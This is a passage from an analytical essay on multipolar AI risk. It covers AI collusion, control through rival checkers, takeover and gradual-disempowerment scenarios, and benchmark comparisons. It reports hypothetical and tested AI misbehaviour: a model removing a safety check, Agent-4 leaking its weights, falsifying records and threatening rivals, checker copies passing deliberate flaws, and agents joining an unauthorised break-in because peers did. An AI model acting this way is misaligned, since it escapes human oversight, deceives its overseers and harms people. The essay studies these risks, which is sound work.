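Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the idea that competition makes superintelligence safe. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would be fatal no matter who built it. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so can't reliably determine what goals the systems will have. If no company knows how to give a superintelligence acceptable goals, people are safe only as long as every company refrains from building one, and each additional company is one more that might go ahead.

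This argument works even if the leader is only slightly ahead. The first superintelligence might act before its rivals are capable enough to stop it, and any that catch up will be misaligned too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reached a more hopeful conclusion by supposing that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single winner would then have a 90% chance of being misaligned, but about a tenth of a large population of systems would be aligned, and people might keep some influence by forming a coalition with them. If the chance of alignment is close to zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a larger population offers almost no protection.

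### Evidence that would count against a single winner

The close race of 2026 is only weak evidence against this view, because most of its supporters would also expect one. Before Bostrom's crossover, most of the improvement in the leading system comes from the rest of the world, and Grace pointed out that the rest of the world is then probably improving at a similar speed. In *AI 2027*, several public models match or exceed OpenBrain's in early 2026, including one with open weights. Suppose someone gives the view a 50% chance of being right, and thinks a close race in 2026 is 80% likely if one system will eventually pull ahead and 95% likely if none will. Seeing the close race should lower their estimate only to 46%.

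The near-equality of frontier models counts more heavily against scenarios in which a lead builds up slowly. If keeping ideas secret or reinvesting profits were already enough to outpace competitors, one company should by now be pulling steadily ahead, but none is doing so in public tests.

A better test will come when AI makes research several times faster. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its US competitors by the time its research is ten times faster. If several real companies reached that speed and still made the same advances within days of each other, the main reason to expect a breakaway would be gone. A gap of a few weeks would be harder to interpret, because companies could make a large advance in that time. Two other findings would also count against a breakaway: competitors kept rediscovering the leader's secret methods, or highly capable AI still needed years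 to build anything that could overpower its rivals.

None of these tests would detect a takeoff that lasts only a week. The race could look even until the last few days, with no unusual speed-up to measure before then. The only strong evidence against such a takeoff would be that AI had been better than people at AI research for some time without progress suddenly speeding up.

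## The case that rival AI systems would side with each other

Competition protects people from a misaligned AI system only if the other systems oppose it. If five developers have equally capable models, and all five models would rather make a deal among themselves than help their developers, people face five opponents instead of one. The same problem comes up inside each company, where a very large number of copies of a single model may or may not be on the same side.

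### How many copies one developer could run

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with merely human abilities could overpower people through sheer numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system already has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations per second:

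10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky didn't think people could avoid the problem by running only a few copies, since an escaped copy would find plenty of spare computers to spread to.

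Current figures give a smaller population. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1/2,000 of what Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), and 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a programmer does in a workday. At 300 billion operations per token, the computing power that trained Grok 4 could run enough copies of a model like GPT-5 to replace 600,000 to 6 million programmers for a year, on the tasks it can do. In practice the number would be lower, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them.

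Developers now own or rent many more chips than their last training run needed, so it makes more sense to count all of their chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, assuming it had computing power equal to 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it had used all of that computing power to run copies, with none for training or experiments, the same method would give about 25 million workers.

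These numbers could still rise or fall a lot. Models often do better when they work on a problem for longer, but Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if each task takes 100 times as much computing power, a developer can run only 1% as many copies when a new model is ready. More efficient software lets a developer run more copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

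So the first human-level system might start with millions of copies rather than hundreds of millions. Those copies would still greatly outnumber the people supervising them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Someone still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

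Karnofsky considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI and would balance each other. He answered that if the AIs collectively want something different from what people want, and are willing to coordinate, all that matters is how their total number and resources compare with those of humans. That is correct if they coordinate, but his essay assumes they will. He asked readers to imagine that AI systems would work together against people "for some weird reason", and about how they might do it he said only that there seemed to be many options, such as email.

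### Why copies might act as one party

Coordination is easier to explain between copies of one model. Suppose a company has one copy write its security software and another check it. If training gave the model some misaligned aim about the state of the world, both copies have that aim, and it makes no difference to the checker which of them achieves it. The checker then has a reason to let a deliberate flaw through. The two don't have to communicate, because each can predict what the other will do by working out what it would do in the other's position. Bostrom's human conspirators lack these advantages and have to worry about what their partners will do after they win.

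Whether copies of a model would side with each other depends on what kind of aim the model has. A copy that aims for a high rating on its own task gains nothing when another copy gets one, and if catching errors earns the rating, it benefits from reporting the other copy. Companies train models largely by rewarding them for completing tasks, which could plausibly produce either this kind of aim or one that copies can pursue together. Copies' aims can also diverge when customers train them further, or when they get different instructions and spend weeks on different work.

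Even copies with identical aims need to know when to act. Karnofsky compared misaligned AIs to a population that puts up with its government until it sees a chance to rise up together. A copy that sees only its own conversation can't easily tell whether such a chance has come, or whether its developer has staged one as a test. Developers who limit what copies can tell each other and don't let them share a memory should see scattered attempts before a coordinated one.

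Similarity also gives the copies shared weaknesses. If people find a way to fool or disable one copy, it will probably work on the millions of others.

### Agreements between different models

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky claimed that different models would also side with each other. He imagined twenty superintelligences with different aims sharing a world with humanity, and thought the obvious outcome was that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

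Rival AI systems could side with each other even if all they shared was an interest in escaping human control. If people switch off or retrain every misaligned system they find, a system that wants to fill the world with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with staples both end up with nothing. Both would do better by working together and taking half the world each. Only systems with exactly opposite aims, where every gain for one was an equal loss for the other, would have nothing to offer each other.

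Whether a system should join such a plan depends on a comparison:

chance that the plan succeeds × share of the proceeds > what the system gets by staying loyal

If AI systems get nothing they want by staying loyal, any chance of success is enough reason to join a takeover. But people can reward loyalty. For a system that values resources in proportion to their amount, a plan with a 10% chance of winning it half the world is worth 5% of the world, so a reliable promise of more than that to any system that exposes the plan should break it up. It is hard to make that promise believable to a system that expects to be retrained afterwards.

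AI systems that conspire also need to trust each other. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences could, because they could reason about each other's code. In his example, people deliberately set two systems against each other. One designs molecular machines and has a secret goal of making staples, while the other checks the designs and has a secret goal of making paperclips. The designer doesn't know the checker's goal, but it can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment from the designer's code, it has a reason to approve them. People can't take part in such deals because they can't reliably predict what a superintelligence's code will do. Yudkowsky added a simpler version for readers who found this too exotic, in which the designer hides in its design a new AI that will visibly divide everything between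 the two systems.

Ordinary bargaining might also become easier. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) speculates that AI systems will send each other parts of their internal representations instead of putting complicated ideas into words. It also suggests that they could settle in seconds the small negotiations that people now abandon because they take too long. Any deal avoids a fight, which could destroy much of what both sides wanted.

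All this supports the claim that superintelligences might reach agreements with each other, but it doesn't show that today's near-equal models could. Nobody can reliably read a language model's aims from its weights, and a model has no special access to its own. Rival companies also keep their best weights from each other, so GPT and Claude models would have to judge each other mainly by behavior, which a deceptive system would fake. Open-weight models are easier to study, but a closed model could examine one without revealing anything about itself.

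If verification did become possible, aligned systems could also use it to prove their aims to one another. Since they would all want roughly what people want, they would have less to negotiate over than a system that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Misaligned systems with large ambitions have a lasting reason to fight. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that an agent that wants as many resources as possible is in serious conflict with anyone else whose goals need resources, even if the goals seem compatible, like making everything red and making everything a cube. A coalition of such agents might break up as soon as one could overpower the others, though perhaps too late to help people.

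### Drexler's reply

Drexler thinks that people can prevent such agreements by choosing how they use AI systems. He writes in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. The essay repeats a list from his 2019 report of the conditions that help or hinder collusion:

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
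|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | few have to take part | many have to take part |
| Effect of one refusal | the others can carry on | the plan fails |
| Similarity | they share a history and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | any system can reach any other | information flows only through a few channels |
| Decisions | they decide repeatedly and see what the others did | each decides once and sees little |
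| Knowledge of the situation | all know these facts, and know that the others do | they lack this shared knowledge |

In Yudkowsky's example, this means replacing the single checker with many, built by different teams from different data. Each checker sees one design and keeps no memory of it. The designer then has to make an offer that every checker accepts, without knowing who the checkers are or whether they understood it. Drexler argued that developers would want most of these features anyway, because several competing proposals give better answers than one and varied critics catch more mistakes.

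He would organize large projects the same way, with no single system handling the whole task at any point. People would choose between competing plans with the help of AI critics, specialized agents would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and other systems would check budgets and legal compliance and report to people.

Yudkowsky's and Drexler's claims are more compatible than they sound. Yudkowsky wrote that setting AIs against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, which leaves open that it may work until then. Drexler's claim requires only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and he wants to use them early, for instance to have competing AI systems plan attacks and defenses in simulations so that people can prepare. They disagree about how much safety people could build before AIs can coordinate, and whether a sufficiently capable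 system would find a way around the restrictions. Neither has strong evidence on the second point. For just two unrestricted superintelligences, a designer and a checker, Yudkowsky seems to have the better argument.

The bigger problem for Drexler is that the AI industry doesn't look much like the right-hand column of his table. The few leading models have similar training, and companies sell them as agents with memory and internet access, which meet other agents repeatedly. A company can follow Drexler's advice for its own safety checks, but nobody arranges the world economy that way. Researchers at King's College London are more hopeful about an unplanned mixture. They argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that a diverse ecosystem of AI systems could balance and correct itself (King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*).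 They also report that AI agents can influence each other without central control, which could correct a misaligned system or spread its misalignment.

### A scenario with three near-equal companies

The most detailed account of rival systems making deals is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in early 2026. In its scenario, OpenBrain starts 2027 one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. China's DeepCent is more than six months behind, so it steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 and turns them into its own model, Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in a form that people cannot read, because this makes the models more capable. Elaris does not do this at first, because it finds misbehavior too hard to spot in such reasoning.

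All three American companies need income, so they release their models early. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medicine, and the model removes a safety check to make the program faster. Four patients die, and the logs show that the model had identified the risk. In a country already angry about lost jobs, the deaths lead to protests and a law that requires companies to submit their best models for government testing. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which turns out to be mostly aligned.

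In September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 develops long-term aims of its own. It expects its developers to notice, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. By then Deep-1, which is also misaligned, runs most of DeepCent's work. It secretly starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks to them. The two agree to something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent. Agent-4 contributes research ideas that make Deep-1 much more capable, and the company renames the improved model Deep-2.

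In the United States, a whistleblower reveals the evidence against Agent-4. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, and the president orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and points to everything suspicious in Elara-3's records, so the human experts can't be sure which system is right. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway and gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to computers elsewhere.

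Agent-4 then publishes its weights and offers its help to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 influence much military technology. Yet they put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and they know that Elara-3 will soon outgrow them. After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data center fails to start a wider war, they contact Elara-3 directly and threaten to use everything they have unless it agrees to a settlement.

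Elara-3 negotiates, and the White House approves the result. Deep-2 gets half of space and Agent-4 gets a quarter. Elara-3 keeps Earth and the last quarter of space on behalf of the United States and its allies. Other governments hear only about an arms control treaty. The three systems design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both agreements. It has the same name as the system that kills almost everyone in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, but in this scenario it keeps to the terms. It runs on special chips, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. The treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months, and then the data centers gradually come back online.

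The author concluded from writing this scenario that a close race pushes companies to spend less on alignment, though this changes little in the story because OpenBrain devoted only 3% of its computing power to alignment even with a large lead. A close race also pushes companies to release powerful models sooner, which probably helps because the public and the government see what AI can do while they can still respond. More companies also means more variety among models, and the author was unsure whether that is good, since it makes both aligned and misaligned systems more likely to appear. Aligned systems benefit from the truth and human support, while misaligned ones can break laws, act without permission and exploit any field in which causing harm is easier than preventing it.

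Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the role-playing exercises his group runs. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. Before reading the scenario, he had not carefully considered two misaligned AIs cooperating like this. He also admitted that it was unrealistic for Agent-4 to let people shut it down without a fight in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.

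### How well the deals hold up

The author argues that Agent-4 and Deep-1 trust each other because each needs the other. Either would betray its partner if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can. This explanation is convincing at the beginning, when Agent-4 has the better ideas and Deep-1 has the computers. It is less convincing a few weeks later, when Deep-2 has absorbed those ideas, is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and sees DeepCent freeze its partner. Deep-2 would lose little by abandoning Agent-4 at that point, yet it stays loyal. Agent-4 becomes useful again only after it has escaped and won over other governments.

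Deep-1 and Agent-4 both descend from Agent-2, so the two misaligned partners are close relatives. Elara-3, which comes from a different company and line of models, opposes them until they threaten it. The story therefore illustrates cooperation between near-copies much better than cooperation among Yudkowsky's twenty unrelated superintelligences. Real models may be related in this way too, since theft and distillation both pass on parts of one model to another.

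Elara-3's failure to win is easier to defend, at least until December. It starts out behind because Elaris kept its reasoning readable for longer. It has to ask people before it acts, and it can't answer Agent-4's lies with its own. But by the time of the negotiations it has the largest share of the world's computing power and a narrow lead, and it still gives away three-quarters of space to two systems that together have perhaps a 10% chance of winning. Deep-2 gets 50% and Agent-4 gets 25%, whereas a fight would be worth less than 7% of everything to Deep-2 and about 3% to Agent-4 if they divided the winnings in the same two-to-one ratio.

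Elara-3 makes the concession because it cares whether people die. If people value survival and a quarter of space almost as highly as all of it, a 10% risk of losing everything is too high, and even a war they would probably win isn't worth fighting. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect to become irrelevant if they wait, so their threat is credible. In other scenarios too, a system that protects people would be easier to blackmail than one that doesn't. The size of the concession is less convincing, because Elara-3 could have offered each of them a tenth of space, which by their own estimate was still far better than fighting.

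The outcome also relies on some generous assumptions. The author made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. One reader doubted that four deaths in a hospital would change anything and guessed that it would take about 10,000. The treaty works only because people had already invested in ways to check what computers are used for. The AIs themselves are not certain that Consensus-1 will honor their deal. The author thought it about as plausible that the treaty would collapse and the two systems would attempt a takeover during a world war, and followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model.

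## The case that control could be lost without any one system taking over

The AI systems in that scenario scheme, threaten and bargain. They don't need to do any of this in another group of scenarios, where people lose control through many ordinary decisions to give AI tasks that it can do better or more cheaply.

People can depend on AI without losing control to it, just as they often delegate decisions but keep the power to change the rules or take the job back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is heading and have no realistic way to regain it. By this definition, disempowered people could still be numerous and rich.

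### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that AI would probably not go wrong through a single malicious system surprising its makers, and he described two other ways it could.

The first concerns goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't.

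Institutions already rely on measurable proxies for what people want, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. The harder AI optimizes a proxy, the further the proxy drifts from the original aim. A police force can reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and advisers can convince investors that their money has changed the world when it hasn't. At first people notice these failures and choose better measures. Later, choosing measures becomes too complicated for them, so they use AI to do it, and that AI also works towards something measurable. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Because people do get richer for a while, informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone sees the problem.

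The second story adds AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and these systems would score well because doing a job well tends to earn more responsibility. Christiano didn't know how common they would be, but he thought they would be hard to get rid of, since rewarding systems that seem trustworthy also rewards skill at seeming trustworthy. For a long time they would mostly be useful. Now and then one would fail badly (an automated company might run off with the money), and people would fix the problem. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them.

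Once society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, influence-seeking systems stand to gain more from what they would control after a collapse than from continuing to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could trigger that collapse. A few systems react badly, the disturbance puts others into conditions they were never trained for, and those fail too. The systems don't have to conspire, since they can all detect a crisis at once, but separately built systems do have to fail on the same occasions, which researchers can partly measure.

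Control could also disappear quietly, for instance if generals gave an order and the automated army ignored it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to take back control after delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. By then, AIs would be doing almost everything in the world, and they would oppose returning control to people.

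### Companies that trade with each other

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, described a "Production Web" of automated companies that ends in human extinction. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it:

| What happens | Why it looks reasonable | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Managers let software run their staff | It makes more profitable decisions | Their say in daily business |
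| Other companies copy them | Those that don't fall behind | The option of keeping human managers |
| Automated companies trade with each other | They negotiate faster and handle more deals | Their role as business partners |
| Companies replace their workers | Machines are quicker and cheaper, and the workers get generous payoffs | Their jobs and inside knowledge |
| Companies stop using ordinary banks | Banks run by people are too slow | The payment records that regulators rely on |
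| Countries loosen their rules | Lenient countries attract the companies and boom | Legal limits on the companies |
| Customers and courts let it continue | Goods are cheap, and antitrust law looks for harm to consumers | The chance to step in early |

By the time people agree that the companies are not acting in their interest, the factories are well defended and supply most basic needs. Shutting them down would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The companies keep expanding until they have used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

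Critch also varied the details to show how little they matter. The result is the same if software replaces the engineers before the managers, or if the banks automate instead of losing their customers. He called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues regardless of who carries out each step. He gave the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting or closing one company would therefore achieve little. Critch wanted to reduce the competitive pressure itself, which may also lead AI developers to neglect safety.

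The argument is weakest where it moves from companies automating to companies becoming indifferent to people. A company that really worked for its shareholders could automate just as completely, trade just as fast, and spend the proceeds on what they want, presumably including breathable air. Even obedient companies might overuse a shared resource, as fishing fleets do, but a working government can limit that. In Critch's story, training has given the companies objectives that nobody understands, and their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Competition explains why these companies automate, but their misalignment explains much of the harm that follows.

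In Critch's "flash war" scenario, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and the war that follows kills everyone. This can happen without either system being misaligned. Putting people in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they act on the same false report.

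*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, AI systems with compatible aims get in each other's way. In conflict, systems with different aims harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, systems cooperate when people were counting on them to compete. The flash war is an example of conflict, and the secret merger of Agent-4 and Deep-1 is an example of collusion. The Production Web is closest to collusion, although its companies agree to nothing beyond ordinary business contracts.

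### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system does what its operator asks. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but the paper puts more weight on the fact that none of these institutions can run without people.

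In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labor. Companies produce what people want, such as coffee, because people have wages to spend, and people earn wages because employers need their work. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and have less influence over what companies produce. Companies that insist on human oversight lose to faster competitors. People also stop training for jobs that AI will soon take, so human skills decline before AI has fully replaced them. People might live comfortably while making fewer and fewer decisions, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which some industries reduce their human staff step by step while others switch as soon as all-AI production becomes cheaper, so unemployment can rise slowly and then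 jump.

Culture has depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers would eventually run out of them. This limited the harm it could do, but the limit disappears if AI systems write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which ended up in training data, and a few lines of text were later enough to make other companies' models behave the same way. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

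States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even dictators can't mistreat everyone. Police can refuse orders, and an army can let a government fall. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated police would also depend less on its citizens, and it would have less to fear from protests.

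These institutions may not keep one another in check. If the state pays everyone an income after their jobs disappear, people come to depend completely on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. A country that restricts AI to protect its citizens' influence may lose power to countries that don't.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a likely stage before any AI acts on its own, in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If such a team's work no longer reflects human values but still wins because it is faster, important work could drift away from what people want.

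### Selection for systems that spread

Competition can also change the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI models appear to meet all three, since developers build new models from old ones and run more copies of the popular ones. Traits that help a model spread then become common, whether or not they are good for people. This can happen without the models wanting to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that selection in nature often favors selfishness.

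*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that AI undergoes a different kind of selection, in which people keep the systems that are useful to them. This favors submissive flatterers over domineering rivals. The argument is good as long as people do the choosing and can tell what is useful. But pleasing an audience can already conflict with serving it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more. This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

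In *MemeEconomy* (2026), AI agents invested in memes in a simulated market. When the agents heard that they could stay only if they met a financial target, all the tested models more often chose content that they had themselves identified as harmful. Yet in competitive markets, the ethical agents earned more overall.

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested whether generosity towards people survives many rounds of competition. AI agents ran 100 simulated farms, half growing barley and half hops, for 100 rounds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. In each round a farm planted seeds, chose whether to trade with a random partner so that both could make beer, and divided its beer between humans and its own expansion. Forty farms then closed, and the farms that had invested more in expansion were more likely to gain the new ones. Each new farm inherited its parent's "constitution",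 a short list of written principles. The agents revised these lists after every round, and each list also had a 25% chance that the model would write one principle anew. All the farms started with a rule to give humans at least half their beer, and three of the four groups also had rules about trading partners:

| Starting rules | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given | Trades completed |
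|---|---|---|---|
| Give half | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't promise at least 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| The same, but give less and relax the refusals when others are selfish | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Giving declined in every group, and in the first three it had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Few agents turned openly selfish. The agents' commitments to humans gradually weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best.

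Refusing to trade works only while most farms do it. A selfish farm surrounded by strict ones finds no partners, but a strict farm surrounded by selfish ones has the same problem and also gives away part of the little beer it makes. Chassang worked this out for a simpler model with *N* farms, in which the strict ones give away a share *s* and farms very rarely switch type at random. In the long run, strict farms dominate for this fraction of the time:

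(1 − s)^(N−1) ÷ [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

With ten farms and half the beer given away, this is about 0.2%. The flexible rule does better because its followers sacrifice less while they are outnumbered.

The speed of the decline means little, because Chassang chose high rates of closure and rewriting to save time. The agents could also read each other's principles, whereas competing companies might not be able to verify such principles. The farms got nothing back from the humans they supplied.

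*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) changes that last assumption. A single fault can disable many copies of a model at once, and people may then have to restore them. If people give priority to models that have helped them, helpfulness acts as insurance and selection can favor it. This requires that people recognize which models helped and that the models can't recover well enough alone. Neither condition is likely to last, because models gain from investing in their own recovery, and people are tempted to leave the work of judging models to others, since everyone shares the benefit. Even when some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline. A more hopeful result is that if AI can't recover without people, a shrinking human population weakens AI as well, and in the paper's model AI then never drives people to extinction.

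Ideas can also spread among AI agents without the agents reproducing. In a 2026 test at OpenAI with roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They shared methods on a message board, where newcomers picked up the goals and mistakes of earlier agents. One agent noted that the break-in was outside its task but continued because its "peers" were doing it, while others refused on ethical grounds. Chassang considers this an early case of selection among ideas. The test also shows how copies can misbehave together without having planned to from the start.

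### If every system obeys its owner

Some of these scenarios depend on misaligned AI. Christiano's cascade requires systems that seek influence, and his first story would be much milder if people could ask AI for actual safety instead of fewer reported crimes. Critch's companies have objectives that nobody chose. But in the flash war, the systems can follow their orders exactly, and Kulveit and colleagues don't assume disobedience either. With selection, systems may obey at first and stop after many generations.

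Critics doubt that obedient systems would let people lose control. They argue that honest assistants would warn their users, who could then vote, sue or change the rules while they still had the power. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argued that "corrigible" AI, which accepts correction, would solve this problem. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people could respond to problems as they appear, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might increase people's effective control, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. The essay rates this kind of disempowerment about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

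A warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. An assistant may tell a manager that automation is weakening human control, but her competitors will automate even if she doesn't. Good advice can also create dependence. In the mathematical model of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), people can achieve less through their own choices as an adviser's influence over them grows, even if their goals stay the same. A benevolent adviser can make up for some of this loss. Honest assistants could also help companies and countries agree on limits. The objection is therefore strong while governments can still enforce such agreements, but much weaker once they cannot.

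People would also still own the AI, but ownership may not preserve their power. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, why ownership wasn't enough protection, since the profits would make people richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud agreed that setting up such protections was a great idea. But his paper notes that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and most people own little. If only large shareholders kept control, most people would still have lost it, though not to AI. Trade may not help people without shares, either. In the model of *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), the most powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker AI systems in any equilibrium.

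Markets might restrain AI in another way. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents divert computing power to tasks that score well but earn the company nothing. As the agents divert more, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which draws some agents back because they also value profit. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every company. That risk lowers expected profits without affecting the agents' scores, so useful work becomes less attractive again. The economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion. With Pinter's central numbers, only the low level is possible, but he got those numbers by asking AI models, so they are weak evidence about how AI behaves.

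The last objection is that two centuries of competition and automation have made people richer and left most of them with jobs. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, so companies and governments still needed people for the rest. If AI can do nearly everything, past automation is a poor guide. Oil states are a closer comparison, but a mixed one, since many give their citizens little say and still provide for them generously.

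Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see themselves losing influence organize and fight back, and Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a stronger objection to a smooth decline than to an eventual loss of control. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be badly directed, and some people in Critch's story demand a shutdown that their governments can't carry out. Jedlička also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

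## How far apart the leading models are

All four views start from the observation that several developers have models of similar ability. How similar the models look depends on which tests researchers use and what they count as catching up.

### Who leads, and for how long

Most comparisons use benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics or programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 of them. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to the results to give each language model one score, with a margin of error. GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 points and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) scores 161.

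GPT-4's year-long lead on this index ended in February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 14 weeks, by OpenAI's o1.

The leading company changes much less often than the leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and its o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months in a row. By the scores in Epoch's table, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, apart from about three weeks in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. OpenAI's margin was often tiny. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only significant differences.

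These were the highest-scoring models of six developers in June 2026:

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | First to reach that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | the same model |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, two weeks earlier |
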